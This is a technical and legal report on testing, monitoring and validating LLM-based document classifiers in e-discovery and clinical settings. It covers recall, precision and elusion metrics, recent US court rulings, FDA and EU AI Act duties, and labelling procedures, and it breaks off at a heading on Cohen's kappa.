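# Deploying LLM-based document classifiers in regulated settings: testing accuracy at the start, monitoring it, and detecting decline

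## How a language model sorts documents, and how its errors are counted

An LLM document classifier is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, that an organisation uses to sort documents into categories. Law firms use such classifiers to find the emails a client must hand over in a lawsuit. Hospitals and medical researchers use them to find clinical notes that record a particular disease or symptom. In both settings someone is accountable for mistakes, and there are usually far too many documents for people to check them all. So the organisation has to measure how often the classifier is wrong on the organisation's own documents before relying on it, and then detect any later decline in accuracy.

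Lawyers call a document "responsive" if it falls within what the other side has asked for, and doctors call a note "positive" if it records the condition being looked for. This report uses "relevant" for both.

### From prompt to label

To build a classifier, a user writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language stating what belongs in the category. Software sends the model the prompt with the text of one document, stores the answer, and goes on to the next document. *TAR 1 Reference Model* (Emory, Pickens and Louis, 2024) gives a simple example in which the prompt states an interest in cows, supplies a sentence about a farmer putting out bales for his bovines, and asks whether the sentence is relevant, yes or no. A keyword search for "cow" would miss that sentence, but an LLM will very likely answer yes. Because an LLM works by generating probable next words, however,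 it can also give an answer other than yes or no. The paper notes that even "giraffe" has some small probability. Whoever sets up the classifier needs a rule for such answers, either counting them as not relevant or passing the document to a person.

Commercial tools return more than a label. For each document, the litigation tool aiR for Review, from the software company Relativity, gives a prediction, a score, a written rationale, a counterargument and citations to the text. In EDRM's *Case Study* (2025), the score runs from 1 (not relevant) through 2 (borderline) to 4 (very relevant). Someone must set the decision threshold and decide whether borderline documents count as relevant. The rationale helps show where a prompt went wrong, but it is weak evidence that the label is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) warns that such explanations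 may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers too trusting. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, whose own tool produces such explanations.

### The older method: learning from labelled examples

Before LLMs, people had to label a batch of documents to train a document classifier. A learning algorithm worked out which features of the wording went with which label, and the resulting classifier predicted labels for the rest. Lawyers adopted this method in the 2010s under the name technology-assisted review (TAR), which has two main forms. In TAR 1, lawyers train the classifier in rounds and test it against a control set, a random sample that people have labelled and kept out of the training. Once the results are good enough, they freeze the classifier and run it on all the documents. In TAR 2, the classifier learns from each decision reviewers make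 throughout the review, and the software keeps moving the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of their queue. The team stops when relevant documents have become scarce.

An LLM can serve as the algorithm in TAR 1. Lawyers reword the prompt instead of adding training examples, compare the new answers with the control set, and repeat. Emory and colleagues compare the algorithm to an engine and TAR 1 to the vehicle around it. The comparison holds at least for measurement, because a control set tests outputs regardless of what produced them, so the methods lawyers developed for counting TAR's errors still apply.

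A language model needs less labelled material to get started than a conventional classifier does. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, written definitions of 17 neurological features and had it mark each feature present or absent in 100 clinic notes, with a supporting excerpt. Averaged over the features, it found 92% of the true cases, and 73% of its "present" marks were correct. The corresponding figures for a conventional classifier trained on 80 of the notes at a time were 24% and 16%. The paper attributes these low figures to the tiny training set, which is probably right.

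The gap can close with more examples. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test that the law firm Redgrave LLP had run on 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. Their own learning method, published in 2016, roughly matched aiR when trained on 2,000 labelled documents. So the LLM's clearest advantage is that it can start without training labels, though measuring its performance still requires labelled documents.

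### Why an accuracy figure belongs to a configuration

An accuracy figure is meaningful only for a specific model version, given specific instructions, on a specific set of documents. A classifier's configuration is everything that fixes its behaviour: the model version, the prompt, settings such as temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the way software prepares the text, and the decision threshold.

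A newer version of a model can miss more cases than the one it replaces. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models, all now old, with the same prompt on 380 hospital notes and 29 conditions. The largest text model in the Qwen 2 family found 68.5% of the true cases. The Qwen 2.5 model of the same size found 58.4%, though fewer of the conditions it marked were wrong. A hospital that upgraded without testing would have missed about 10 more of every 100 true cases.

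There is less evidence on the effects of the prompt and settings. When Hier and colleagues varied the temperature and the length of their definitions and rules, the share of true cases found ranged from 58% to 67%. They call the differences modest, but they tested only ten notes, too few to tell a real effect from chance.

Changing the threshold can change the result even if the model stays the same. In the Redgrave test, aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, but only under what Cormack and Grossman call the liberal reading, which counts as relevant both "marginal" documents and those on which the tool returned an error. Human review after classification also affects the result. When a document had to pass both aiR and a team of junior lawyers, the figure dropped to 59.5%, largely because the lawyers had rejected a third of the documents the expert considered relevant. Anyone quoting a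 result should therefore say whether it describes the classifier alone or the classifier plus reviewers.

A classifier's accuracy also depends on the documents and on what the category means locally. *Fast, Accurate Assignment of Clinical Diagnoses From Patient Notes* (Martin, Payan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that included the hospital's own practices for diagnosing pneumonia. A hospital with different practices would need a different prompt and a new measurement of accuracy. One project can also contain several classifiers. In a lawsuit that Relativity describes, the team grouped 46 document requests into ten prompts, each of which could have its own cut-off and could fail while the others worked.

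Ahmadia and colleagues write that validation represents "the accuracy of a specific model configuration on a defined document population." A vendor's headline accuracy figure describes someone else's configuration and documents, so it is at most a reason to try the product.

### Four outcomes, and what to compute from them

Scoring a classifier means comparing its labels with reference labels, which are treated as correct. These usually come from an expert, who can be wrong. Each document then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is relevant and whether the classifier marked it as relevant. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. The classifier finds 1,600 of them, misses 400, wrongly marks 800 others as relevant, and correctly leaves the remaining 97,200 unmarked.

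| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier marks it relevant | 1,600 true positives (TP) | 800 false positives (FP) | 2,400 |
| Classifier discards it | 400 false negatives (FN) | 97,200 true negatives (TN) | 97,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. The 97,600 documents in the second row form the discard set.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
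|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (medicine: sensitivity) | share of relevant documents that the classifier finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Precision (medicine: positive predictive value) | share of its "relevant" marks that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% |
| Specificity | share of irrelevant documents that it discards | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.2% |
| Prevalence (litigation: richness) | share of all documents that are relevant | (TP + FN) / all | 2% |
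| Elusion rate | share of the discard set that is relevant | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.41% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
| Plain accuracy | share of all labels that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 98.8% |

Plain accuracy is misleading when few documents are relevant. In a collection where 2% of documents are relevant, a classifier can miss a fifth of them and still score 98.8%. A classifier that marked nothing would score 98%, because it would be right about every irrelevant document. Plain accuracy is even more misleading in the Redgrave test, where an expert's random sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones. Cormack and Grossman give aiR's recall as 87.7% and its precision as 28.6%, which correspond to 64 relevant documents found, 9 missed and 160 irrelevant documents wrongly marked. Its plain accuracy was therefore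 83.1%, lower than the 92.7% it would have scored by marking nothing.

The elusion rate misleads in a subtler way. It is popular in litigation because it is cheap to estimate: draw a sample from the discard set, have lawyers read it, count the relevant documents. A result of 0.41% then invites the thought that the classifier caught the other 99.59%. But elusion is a share of the discard set, while recall is a share of the relevant documents, and the two connect only through the sizes of those groups:

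recall = 1 − (elusion rate × size of discard set) / number of relevant documents

In the example, recall is 1 − 400 / 2,000, or 80%. The classifier that marks nothing has an elusion rate of just 2%, equal to the prevalence, but its recall is zero. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, a tenth of them relevant, in which elusion is 5% and recall is 55%.

*CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* reports 96% sensitivity, or recall (43 out of 45), for an LLM workflow that screened 210,761 clinical summaries for dementia and other brain conditions. That figure comes from checking 100 summaries by hand. Half of them came from the 8,400 or fewer that the workflow had marked positive, and only 25 from the roughly 193,000 that its first step had discarded. Two of those 25 turned out to be relevant. If that 8% held for all the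 discarded summaries, the workflow missed about 15,000 relevant ones, more than twice as many as it found, and its recall was closer to a third. Twenty-five summaries are far too few to establish that 8% rate, and the true rate may be much lower, but they are also too few to support the 96% figure.

Precision also has a weakness, because it changes with prevalence. If the example classifier's recall stays at 80% and its specificity at 99.2%, its precision is 96% when 20% of the documents are relevant, but only about 16% when 0.2% are. The classifier wrongly marks about as many documents in both cases, but correctly marks far fewer in the second because there are fewer relevant ones to find. A pilot on a hand-picked set with a high share of relevant documents will therefore overstate the classifier's precision.

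Two of the small models in Mukherjee and colleagues' test show why recall and precision have to be read together. One reached 100% recall at 15.1% precision. The conditions were present in 15.1% of all the note-and-condition pairs, so this model did little more than answer yes every time. The other hardly ever answered yes, and had 90.6% precision but only 7.5% recall. F1 is low for both models, at 26% and 14%, because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two parts. F1 also gives recall and precision equal weight, which suits a ranking of models better than a lawsuit or a clinic, where missing a document and including a needless one seldom do equal harm.

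A single F1 score can also hide large differences between categories. For the Llama models in the same test, F1 averaged 77% on hypertension and 12% on drug abuse. The score depends, too, on how the scorer treats unusable answers. One model gave no usable answer in 65% of cases. Its F1 was 58.7% when those cases were left out and 5.4% when they were counted as errors.

### Testing once, and watching afterwards

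An organisation runs a baseline test before it relies on the classifier. The organisation fixes the configuration, draws documents from its own collection, has people label them, and computes recall and precision. Monitoring starts once the classifier is in use, and checks whether those figures still hold for incoming documents. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), a framework written at Google, separates the two in the same way, with a "validation gate" before deployment and checks for drift after it. The paper also states that a deployed classifier will inevitably degrade, but gives no measurements to support this. "Inevitably" is too strong, but an organisation cannot assume that accuracy will hold either.

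How much initial testing and ongoing monitoring each matter depends on the work. A lawsuit often has a mostly fixed collection of documents and an end date, so Ahmadia and colleagues recommend one test before the full run and, in most cases, a second when the review is over, since documents are often added along the way. Monitoring matters more in a hospital, where new notes keep arriving for years.

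Monitoring is harder than initial testing because new documents come without reference labels and the figures that are easy to watch barely change. Suppose recall in the example falls from 80% to 60%, so that the classifier misses 800 relevant documents instead of 400, and nothing else changes. Accuracy falls from 98.8% to 98.4%, the elusion rate rises from 0.41% to 0.82%, and the share of documents marked relevant falls from 2.4% to 2.0%. Only that share can be measured without labelling any documents, and it would also fall if there were fewer relevant documents that month.

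## What courts and regulators require

Hardly any laws set a minimum recall for document classifiers or specify how often they must be re-tested. American court rules require a reasonable search. Exact figures that bind a party usually come from an agreement between the parties that a judge has made into an order. In healthcare, duties apply mainly to software that counts as a medical device, and much document-sorting software does not. The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter requirements on uses it classes as high-risk, but it does not regulate most document review. Agencies have also published guidance and requests for comment on monitoring AI, but neither is binding in itself.

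### Rule 26: a reasonable search, signed by a lawyer

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The main federal rule, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, limits discovery to material that is relevant, not protected by privilege (which covers confidential legal advice, among other things) and "proportional to the needs of the case" (Rule 26(b)(1)). Judges weigh the amount at stake, the parties' resources and the importance of the documents against the burden of finding them. If raising recall from 80% to 90% would require lawyers to read another 200,000 documents, a party can therefore argue that the gain is not worth the cost.

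Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign every response to a document request. The signature certifies that the lawyer made "a reasonable inquiry" before signing and that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. It does not certify that the response is complete and correct, as a signature on the disclosures that open a case does. So a lawyer whose classifier missed a fifth of the relevant documents has not necessarily certified anything false. But if the lawyer had no reasonable basis for trusting the classifier, the court must impose a sanction unless there was substantial justification.

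*Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, an article in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, argues that when no person reads most of the documents, a reasonable inquiry consists of prompt design, sampling and validation records. The article is commentary and has no legal force, but it is hard to see what else a lawyer could point to.

Rule 26(e) comes closest to imposing a monitoring duty. A party that learns its response was materially incomplete or incorrect must correct it in a timely manner, unless the other side already has the information. The rule does not require parties to keep re-testing, but a firm cannot ignore a second sample showing that its classifier missed half the relevant documents.

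### Schulte v. LinkedIn: no right to the other side's error rates

Plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust case in the Northern District of California, tried to obtain a classifier's error rates by court order. They subscribe to LinkedIn's paid service and accuse the company of monopolising its market. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings and said it would run the resulting documents through aiR for Review, Relativity's LLM tool. After the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn added that it had used no training set, that aiR's classifications of responsiveness would be final, and that people would check samples from each category.

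According to *"Search, Forward" with AI* by HaystackID, a company that sells discovery services, the plaintiffs first asked about error, recall and precision rates, and about how LinkedIn would handle disagreements between the tool and its lawyers. In their motion, they asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people validating aiR's predictions. They also asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering documents with search terms first, and to make it run aiR over the complete files of all 19 employees whose documents were being searched.

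Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of this in an order signed on June 30. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes her two grounds for denying the plaintiffs the metrics. The first was the existing order on electronically stored information (the "ESI order"), which required a party only to disclose that it intended to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to screen out documents. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had already complied. The second was a general reluctance to allow "discovery on discovery", demands to inspect how the other side conducted its search. A party must first identify a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents to be reviewed, 204,444, which Beeler held was not enough.

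She found that the plaintiffs had never shown that the 25 search strings were too narrow. Running aiR on everything would also have been costly, since two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days.

In Schulte, nobody asked the court to decide whether an LLM may make the final decision in document review. The plaintiffs did not object to it, and the judge raised no concern of her own. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, nevertheless calls Schulte the first federal decision to accept an LLM in that role. Peck wrote the 2012 opinion that first approved TAR, when he was a magistrate judge. The Schulte order contains no finding that aiR was accurate, and it does not bind other courts. A firm can cite it to resist handing over its metrics, but it doesn't help show that a classifier works.

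The ruling also puts the requesting party in a difficult position because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion. The documents a classifier missed are not in the production, and a production with 60% recall can look as orderly as one with 90%. To show a specific deficiency, the requesting party has to find other evidence of gaps, such as an email thread with messages missing or a document that a third party produced and the opponent did not.

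### FTC v. Uber: a sample of the rejected documents

Two days later Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, partly granted a request from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was suing Uber. Uber was using TAR with a classifier trained on its reviewers' decisions. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes much of the order.

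The FTC thought Uber was producing too few documents. Uber had described a first batch of about 18,000 as a quarter of the total, so the FTC projected about 72,000. Uber said the final figure would be nearer 156,000 because its estimate had left out Slack messages. The two sides also disagreed about why Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents responsive. Uber said its broad search terms had swept in a lot of irrelevant material. The FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

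Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, taken from the set first used to train the model. Uber objected that these documents were protected as work product, meaning material a lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Hixson replied that on this reasoning the responsive documents would be protected too, and no review would ever lead to a production. He refused the FTC's other request, to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was 11 days away, so his refusal doesn't settle whether 75% is good enough.

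A training-set sample like this checks the work of the people who labeled the documents. If Uber's reviewers had misread the requests, the classifier could have copied their decisions, scored high recall against their labels, and still missed much of what the FTC was entitled to. An LLM classifier may have no training set to sample. The nearest equivalents are its prompt and the human labels used to check it, and the Uber order does not settle whether a court would let the opposing party inspect them.

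The two rulings can just barely be reconciled. The FTC had a specific theory of what had gone wrong and a sample that could test it, while the Schulte plaintiffs had little more than a document count and an ESI order that required almost nothing. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that courts were already split on how much a party must disclose about TAR, and they expect the split to continue where no ESI protocol settles the question.

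### James v. Cerebras: what parties can agree to

The most detailed requirements of the three come from James v. Cerebras Systems, where neither side contested them. In that case, authors are suing an AI chip company that also released language models, which they allege it trained on pirated books. The week after Schulte, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman signed an ESI protocol that the two sides had negotiated, with a separate appendix on AI review. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* summarises the protocol, and the lawyer Kelly Twigger explains the appendix in a podcast episode, *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*.

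A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose nearly the whole configuration: the identity and version of each model, where it runs, all prompts and settings, and the thresholds that separate categories. It must send the other side any change to a prompt, with the edits marked, within three business days. It must also report how often it adjusted the model or prompts and how the results changed. Twigger concludes that this probably means documenting every model update as well. That could be harder than disclosing the prompts if the vendor updates the tool often.

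The protocol also requires the party to sample the documents the AI excluded and report prevalence, recall, precision and elusion. The sample must be large enough for 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. That takes roughly 2,400 documents, compared with under 400 at the five-point margin that Twigger describes as common in TAR. The parties expect elusion to stay at or below 3%, a limit that can still allow poor recall when relevant documents are rare. If elusion exceeds the limit, the parties must confer and take corrective measures, but the production is not void.

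Twigger stresses that neither Rule 26 nor Rule 34, the rule on producing documents, required any of this. She would not have agreed to it herself. She guesses that the defence lawyers, some of whom also represent OpenAI in similar copyright cases, preferred a strict agreement to a long series of motions. Once a judge signs such an agreement, however, it binds the parties like any other order, and breaking it can bring sanctions. This one is also expensive to follow, so it is a poor template for a small case.

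Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares Cerebras with Schulte and concludes that a party that wants its opponent's error rates should negotiate for them at the start. The ESI order in Schulte dated from 2023, and the plaintiffs never tried to amend it.

The law is least settled on whether prompts must be disclosed. A lawyer's prompt resembles the written instructions that firms have long given to human reviewers, and those are generally protected as work product. Berman and colleagues advise labelling prompts as work product but say it is not yet clear whether courts will agree. Expert witnesses are in a weaker position. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that an expert had to disclose the prompts her team used to choose which documents she would read, because they were part of the basis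 for her opinions under Rule 26. Her team had not kept a complete record of them. Saving every version of a prompt takes little effort, and a firm that does so can still argue later about who may see it.

### England: a duty to cooperate

In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* has governed the exchange of documents, called disclosure, in the Business and Property Courts since October 2022. These courts hear most large commercial cases. The practice direction requires lawyers to cooperate to promote "reliable, efficient and cost-effective" disclosure, including through technology, as quoted by the law firm B P Collins in *How technology assisted review is helping parties to work smarter*. The Ministry's *Disclosure Review Document*, a form that parties complete together, directs them to consider technology for reviewing documents. Parties therefore have to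 discuss their method earlier than many American litigants do, but they still choose the test themselves because the practice direction sets no recall target.

A separate English court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, considered AI review in Gormsen v. Meta in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, it declined to require or forbid the technology, and described it as neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks. That description does not extend to the arrangement in Schulte, where aiR made the final decisions.

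### When sorting medical documents makes a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software, including software for running a health facility, such as billing and scheduling, so a classifier that sorts notes for insurance claims is not a device. A classifier that only picks out past records for a research study is not normally intended for diagnosis or treatment.

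Classifiers that influence a patient's care are harder cases. The Act exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with ordinary medical information, it gives recommendations to a health professional, and it lets that professional independently review the basis for them. A tool that flags notes suggesting undiagnosed pneumonia may qualify if it shows the doctor the sentences it relied on, but probably not if it shows only a score. A rationale written by the model is a doubtful substitute for the source text. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the statute, but only the statute is legally binding.

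When a classifier is a medical device, the manufacturer has most of the duties, including investigating complaints and reporting serious harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they have no general duty under device law to sample documents and re-measure the classifier's recall. Manufacturers that expect to update a model can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

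On September 30, 2025, the FDA published a request for comment on measuring how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. The agency asked which measures developers and hospitals rely on after deployment, where their data come from, how they detect a decline, and what triggers a response. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The request imposes no duties, and a hospital's billing classifier would have been outside its scope because it concerned devices.

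*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices and found that only 9% described a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer may have a surveillance plan that the public summary leaves out, so others go a little too far when they cite this figure as the share of AI tools with such a plan. Most of the devices also analyse medical images, so the figure is weak evidence about document classifiers. The finding still means that a hospital buying an approved tool cannot assume that anyone else is checking its accuracy.

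### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. Under Article 15, a provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life, and state in the instructions what the accuracy is and which metrics were used to measure it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it is on the market.

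Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties come much closer to a monitoring requirement than anything in the American rules, although Article 26 does not specify audit samples or any other method.

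Few document classifiers are high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that filter job applications and systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law. A system that sorts a client's emails for disclosure at a law firm does neither. The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks within the listed areas, and its preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. In medicine, a classifier is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment.

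A hospital can also take on a provider's duties without intending to. If it repurposes a general-purpose model for a high-risk use, the Act treats the hospital as the provider of the resulting system. Writing a prompt that tells the model to sort patients' notes to guide diagnosis could be enough.

Under the Act as adopted, the duties for listed uses were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Organisations with a high-risk classifier should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

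### Limits on keeping samples and logs

Testing and monitoring depend on records that confidentiality rules may require an organisation to delete. In litigation, these rules come mainly from protective orders, which control what a party may do with confidential documents it receives. In Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case in Kansas, the order required anyone who intended to submit such documents to an AI tool to first certify in writing that the tool was secure, that unauthorised people could not access the documents, and that the party could delete them when the case ended. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes how Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave an AI program access to Airbnb's files on his own computer without certifying anything. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but on December 2, 2026, the judge ruled that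 giving the program access amounted to submitting the files.

Tillman also conceded that he could erase his own folder but could not confirm that the AI provider's backups were erased. A law firm using a hosted classifier has the same problem unless its contract covers the provider's copies. Some courts now require such a contract. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*, reports an order that allows confidential material in an AI tool only if the contract bars the provider from training on it and includes a right to have it deleted.

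These orders mostly affect a firm that is sorting documents it received from the other side. They can stop it from keeping a labelled sample from one case as a fixed test set for the next, because re-running the test requires the text of the documents. US privacy law similarly limits the use of patient records. A hospital may use them to assess quality, but generally only to the extent necessary, and an outside vendor that handles them needs a contract with specific safeguards.

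Deleting all records carries its own risk. The Cerebras protocol requires parties to keep logs of prompt changes and configuration records. In a memorandum on December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors investigating a company to consider whether its records reliably show what its AI systems did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum specifically tells prosecutors to examine whether choosing "zero data retention" was reasonable. Under that arrangement, the model's provider stores no prompts or outputs. The memorandum also says that it creates no new legal obligations.

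An organisation can often satisfy both demands by having the provider keep nothing and keeping a log itself. The log needs to include the configuration, the date, each document's ID, the classifier's label and any human label. The organisation can then recompute the classifier's recall and precision years later, even after deleting the documents, but without the documents it can't check whether the human labels were right.

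## Deciding which label is correct

A test measures a classifier's agreement with the reference labels, so mistakes in those labels distort the result. If an expert overlooks a relevant email that the classifier finds, the test counts a false positive. If both overlook it, the test counts no error. Before testing, an organisation therefore has to decide who labels the documents, what the labellers may see, and who settles their disagreements.

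### Slips, unclear criteria and differences of opinion

Sometimes two people label a document differently because one of them made a mistake. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a contract lawyer who was looking for emails about destroying documents and rejected one whose sender wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am".

In other cases the criterion is unclear. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) describes a test in which annotators and a program looked for the earliest date of each condition. Some notes dated an injury only as "about a decade ago". The annotators recorded an approximate date and the program did not, which counted as a miss. A written rule about vague dates would have prevented the conflict.

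Competent experts can also disagree when they apply the same clear rule to the same text. For example, two doctors might differ on whether a note describing a slight change in a blood test records a relapse.

The remedy for a wrong or disputed label depends on the cause. A second reader catches slips, and better instructions fix an unclear criterion. When experts really disagree, the organisation can appoint someone to decide, or score the classifier twice, counting the disputed documents first as relevant and then as not relevant.

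Grossman and Cormack investigated which cause was most common. They used labels from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which law students and contract lawyers labelled about 49,000 documents for seven mock document requests. Competing research teams could appeal any label to a senior lawyer. The senior lawyers overturned 29% of the "responsive" labels and under 3% of the others. Grossman and Cormack then re-read a sample of the overturned labels. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and considered the remaining 5% or so arguable.

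So most of these disagreements were slips. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, a longer version of the study, Grossman and Cormack (2012) describe asking eleven volunteers, most of them well-known lawyers or judges in the field, to pick out by eye which of 25 printed letter T's were taller than they were wide. They gave nine different answers, although measuring with a ruler would have given the right answer each time. Disagreement alone therefore does not prove that a question has no right answer.

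The 90% figure probably overstates how common slips are, because the sample contained only successful appeals, and borderline labels were less likely to be appealed or overturned. The senior lawyers were also fallible. Grossman, who had been one of them, re-read ten of her most doubtful decisions without seeing her earlier answers and confirmed only five.

Evidence from a real lawsuit suggests otherwise. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) studied experienced Irish barristers who worked in pairs on a claim of about $1 billion. Both members of a pair received the same briefing, yet their agreement on shared documents ranged from 56% in one category to 97% in another. The lawyers who checked their work disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.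 In three categories graded on a four-level scale, the two barristers' grades were at least two levels apart on 11% to 20% of documents. The paper concludes that a "gold standard" of relevance is unlikely to exist, although Grossman and Cormack, who co-wrote it, had argued in 2012 that one could be built.

The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference. The 2009 exercise had seven requests, each with written guidelines from a senior lawyer. The Irish barristers worked with broad categories that combined several requests drafted by opposing parties. A firm can expect most disagreements to be slips only when its criterion is precise.

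### A labelling procedure

1. **Write down the criteria, with borderline examples.** If the category is "document destruction", the guide should state whether an email about deleting duplicate copies counts. The prompt should follow the same criteria, but Ahmadia and colleagues advise that whoever writes the prompt should not label the control set or see what is in it.

2. **Have two qualified people label each document independently.** If that costs too much, they can share a portion of the documents. The Irish team gave each barrister an extra 10% from a partner's pile, which helped it notice when someone's idea of relevance had shifted. Late in one category, a barrister marked 97% of a batch relevant while two colleagues working from the same queue had fallen to 15% and 3%.

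3. **Hide the classifier's answers.** Labellers should not see its label, score or rationale. The sample should also mix documents that the classifier kept with documents that it discarded, so that nobody can infer the answer from the pile a document came from.

4. **Send disagreements to a senior expert.** In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements using the same view of the patient's record as the two annotators, and each settled case was assigned to one of five kinds of disagreement. The study excluded questions that the haematologist could not answer. That is reasonable, but it removes some of the hardest cases, so the test report should give their number.

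5. **Save the blind labels and compute the score, then look again at the conflicts.** Labellers now see the classifier's answer wherever it differs from theirs and may change their own label. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every change and calculating the "self-overturn" rate, which shows how often labellers reversed themselves.

Elusion tests usually don't follow the third step. Every document in the sample comes from the discard set, so the reader knows what the classifier decided, and the firm would like the reader to find as little as possible. In one category of the Irish case, estimated recall was 89% when the original reviewers read the discard sample and 15% when a different pair did. In another category the outside pair produced the higher figure, 93% against the original reviewers' 67%, so the estimate depended heavily on who was reading, whatever their incentives. A third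 category was so loosely worded that readers could reject almost everything, and the two tests gave recall of 98% and 100%. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that a recall estimate is meaningful only if the labels are independent of the process under test.

### Should labellers see the classifier's answer?

The second look in step 5 catches mistakes in the human labels. For *Beyond human gold standards*, two reviewers and an adjudicator labelled 1,020 abstracts of medical trials according to whether the treatment was a drug. At least four language models disagreed with the human label on 88 abstracts, and the researchers changed 38 of those labels. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, an expert reviewed the test messages on which a model and trained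 student annotators disagreed. The model alone was wrong in 55% of these conflicts, both were wrong in 6%, and the students alone were wrong in the other 39%, which would have been counted as model errors without the review.

A fluent rationale can persuade an expert to give up a correct label. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the expert in the Redgrave test changed 10 of 151 labels after reading the tool's rationales. The count alone does not show whether each change fixed an error or introduced one.

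The second look also favours the classifier because labellers re-read only the documents where they disagreed with it. When the only labels are relevant and not relevant, changing a label in a conflict means agreeing with the classifier, so every change raises its score. Labellers don't review the mistakes they share with the classifier. *Beyond human gold standards* puts the accuracy of its original human labels at 96.3% based on the 38 changes, but that is closer to an upper limit, because nobody looked for errors that the models had also made.

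The second look is still worth doing if the organisation reports the scores from before and after it. The organisation can also include some documents on which the labeller and classifier agreed, without saying which ones. Another expert, who has seen neither the earlier labels nor the rationales, can then check every changed label.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

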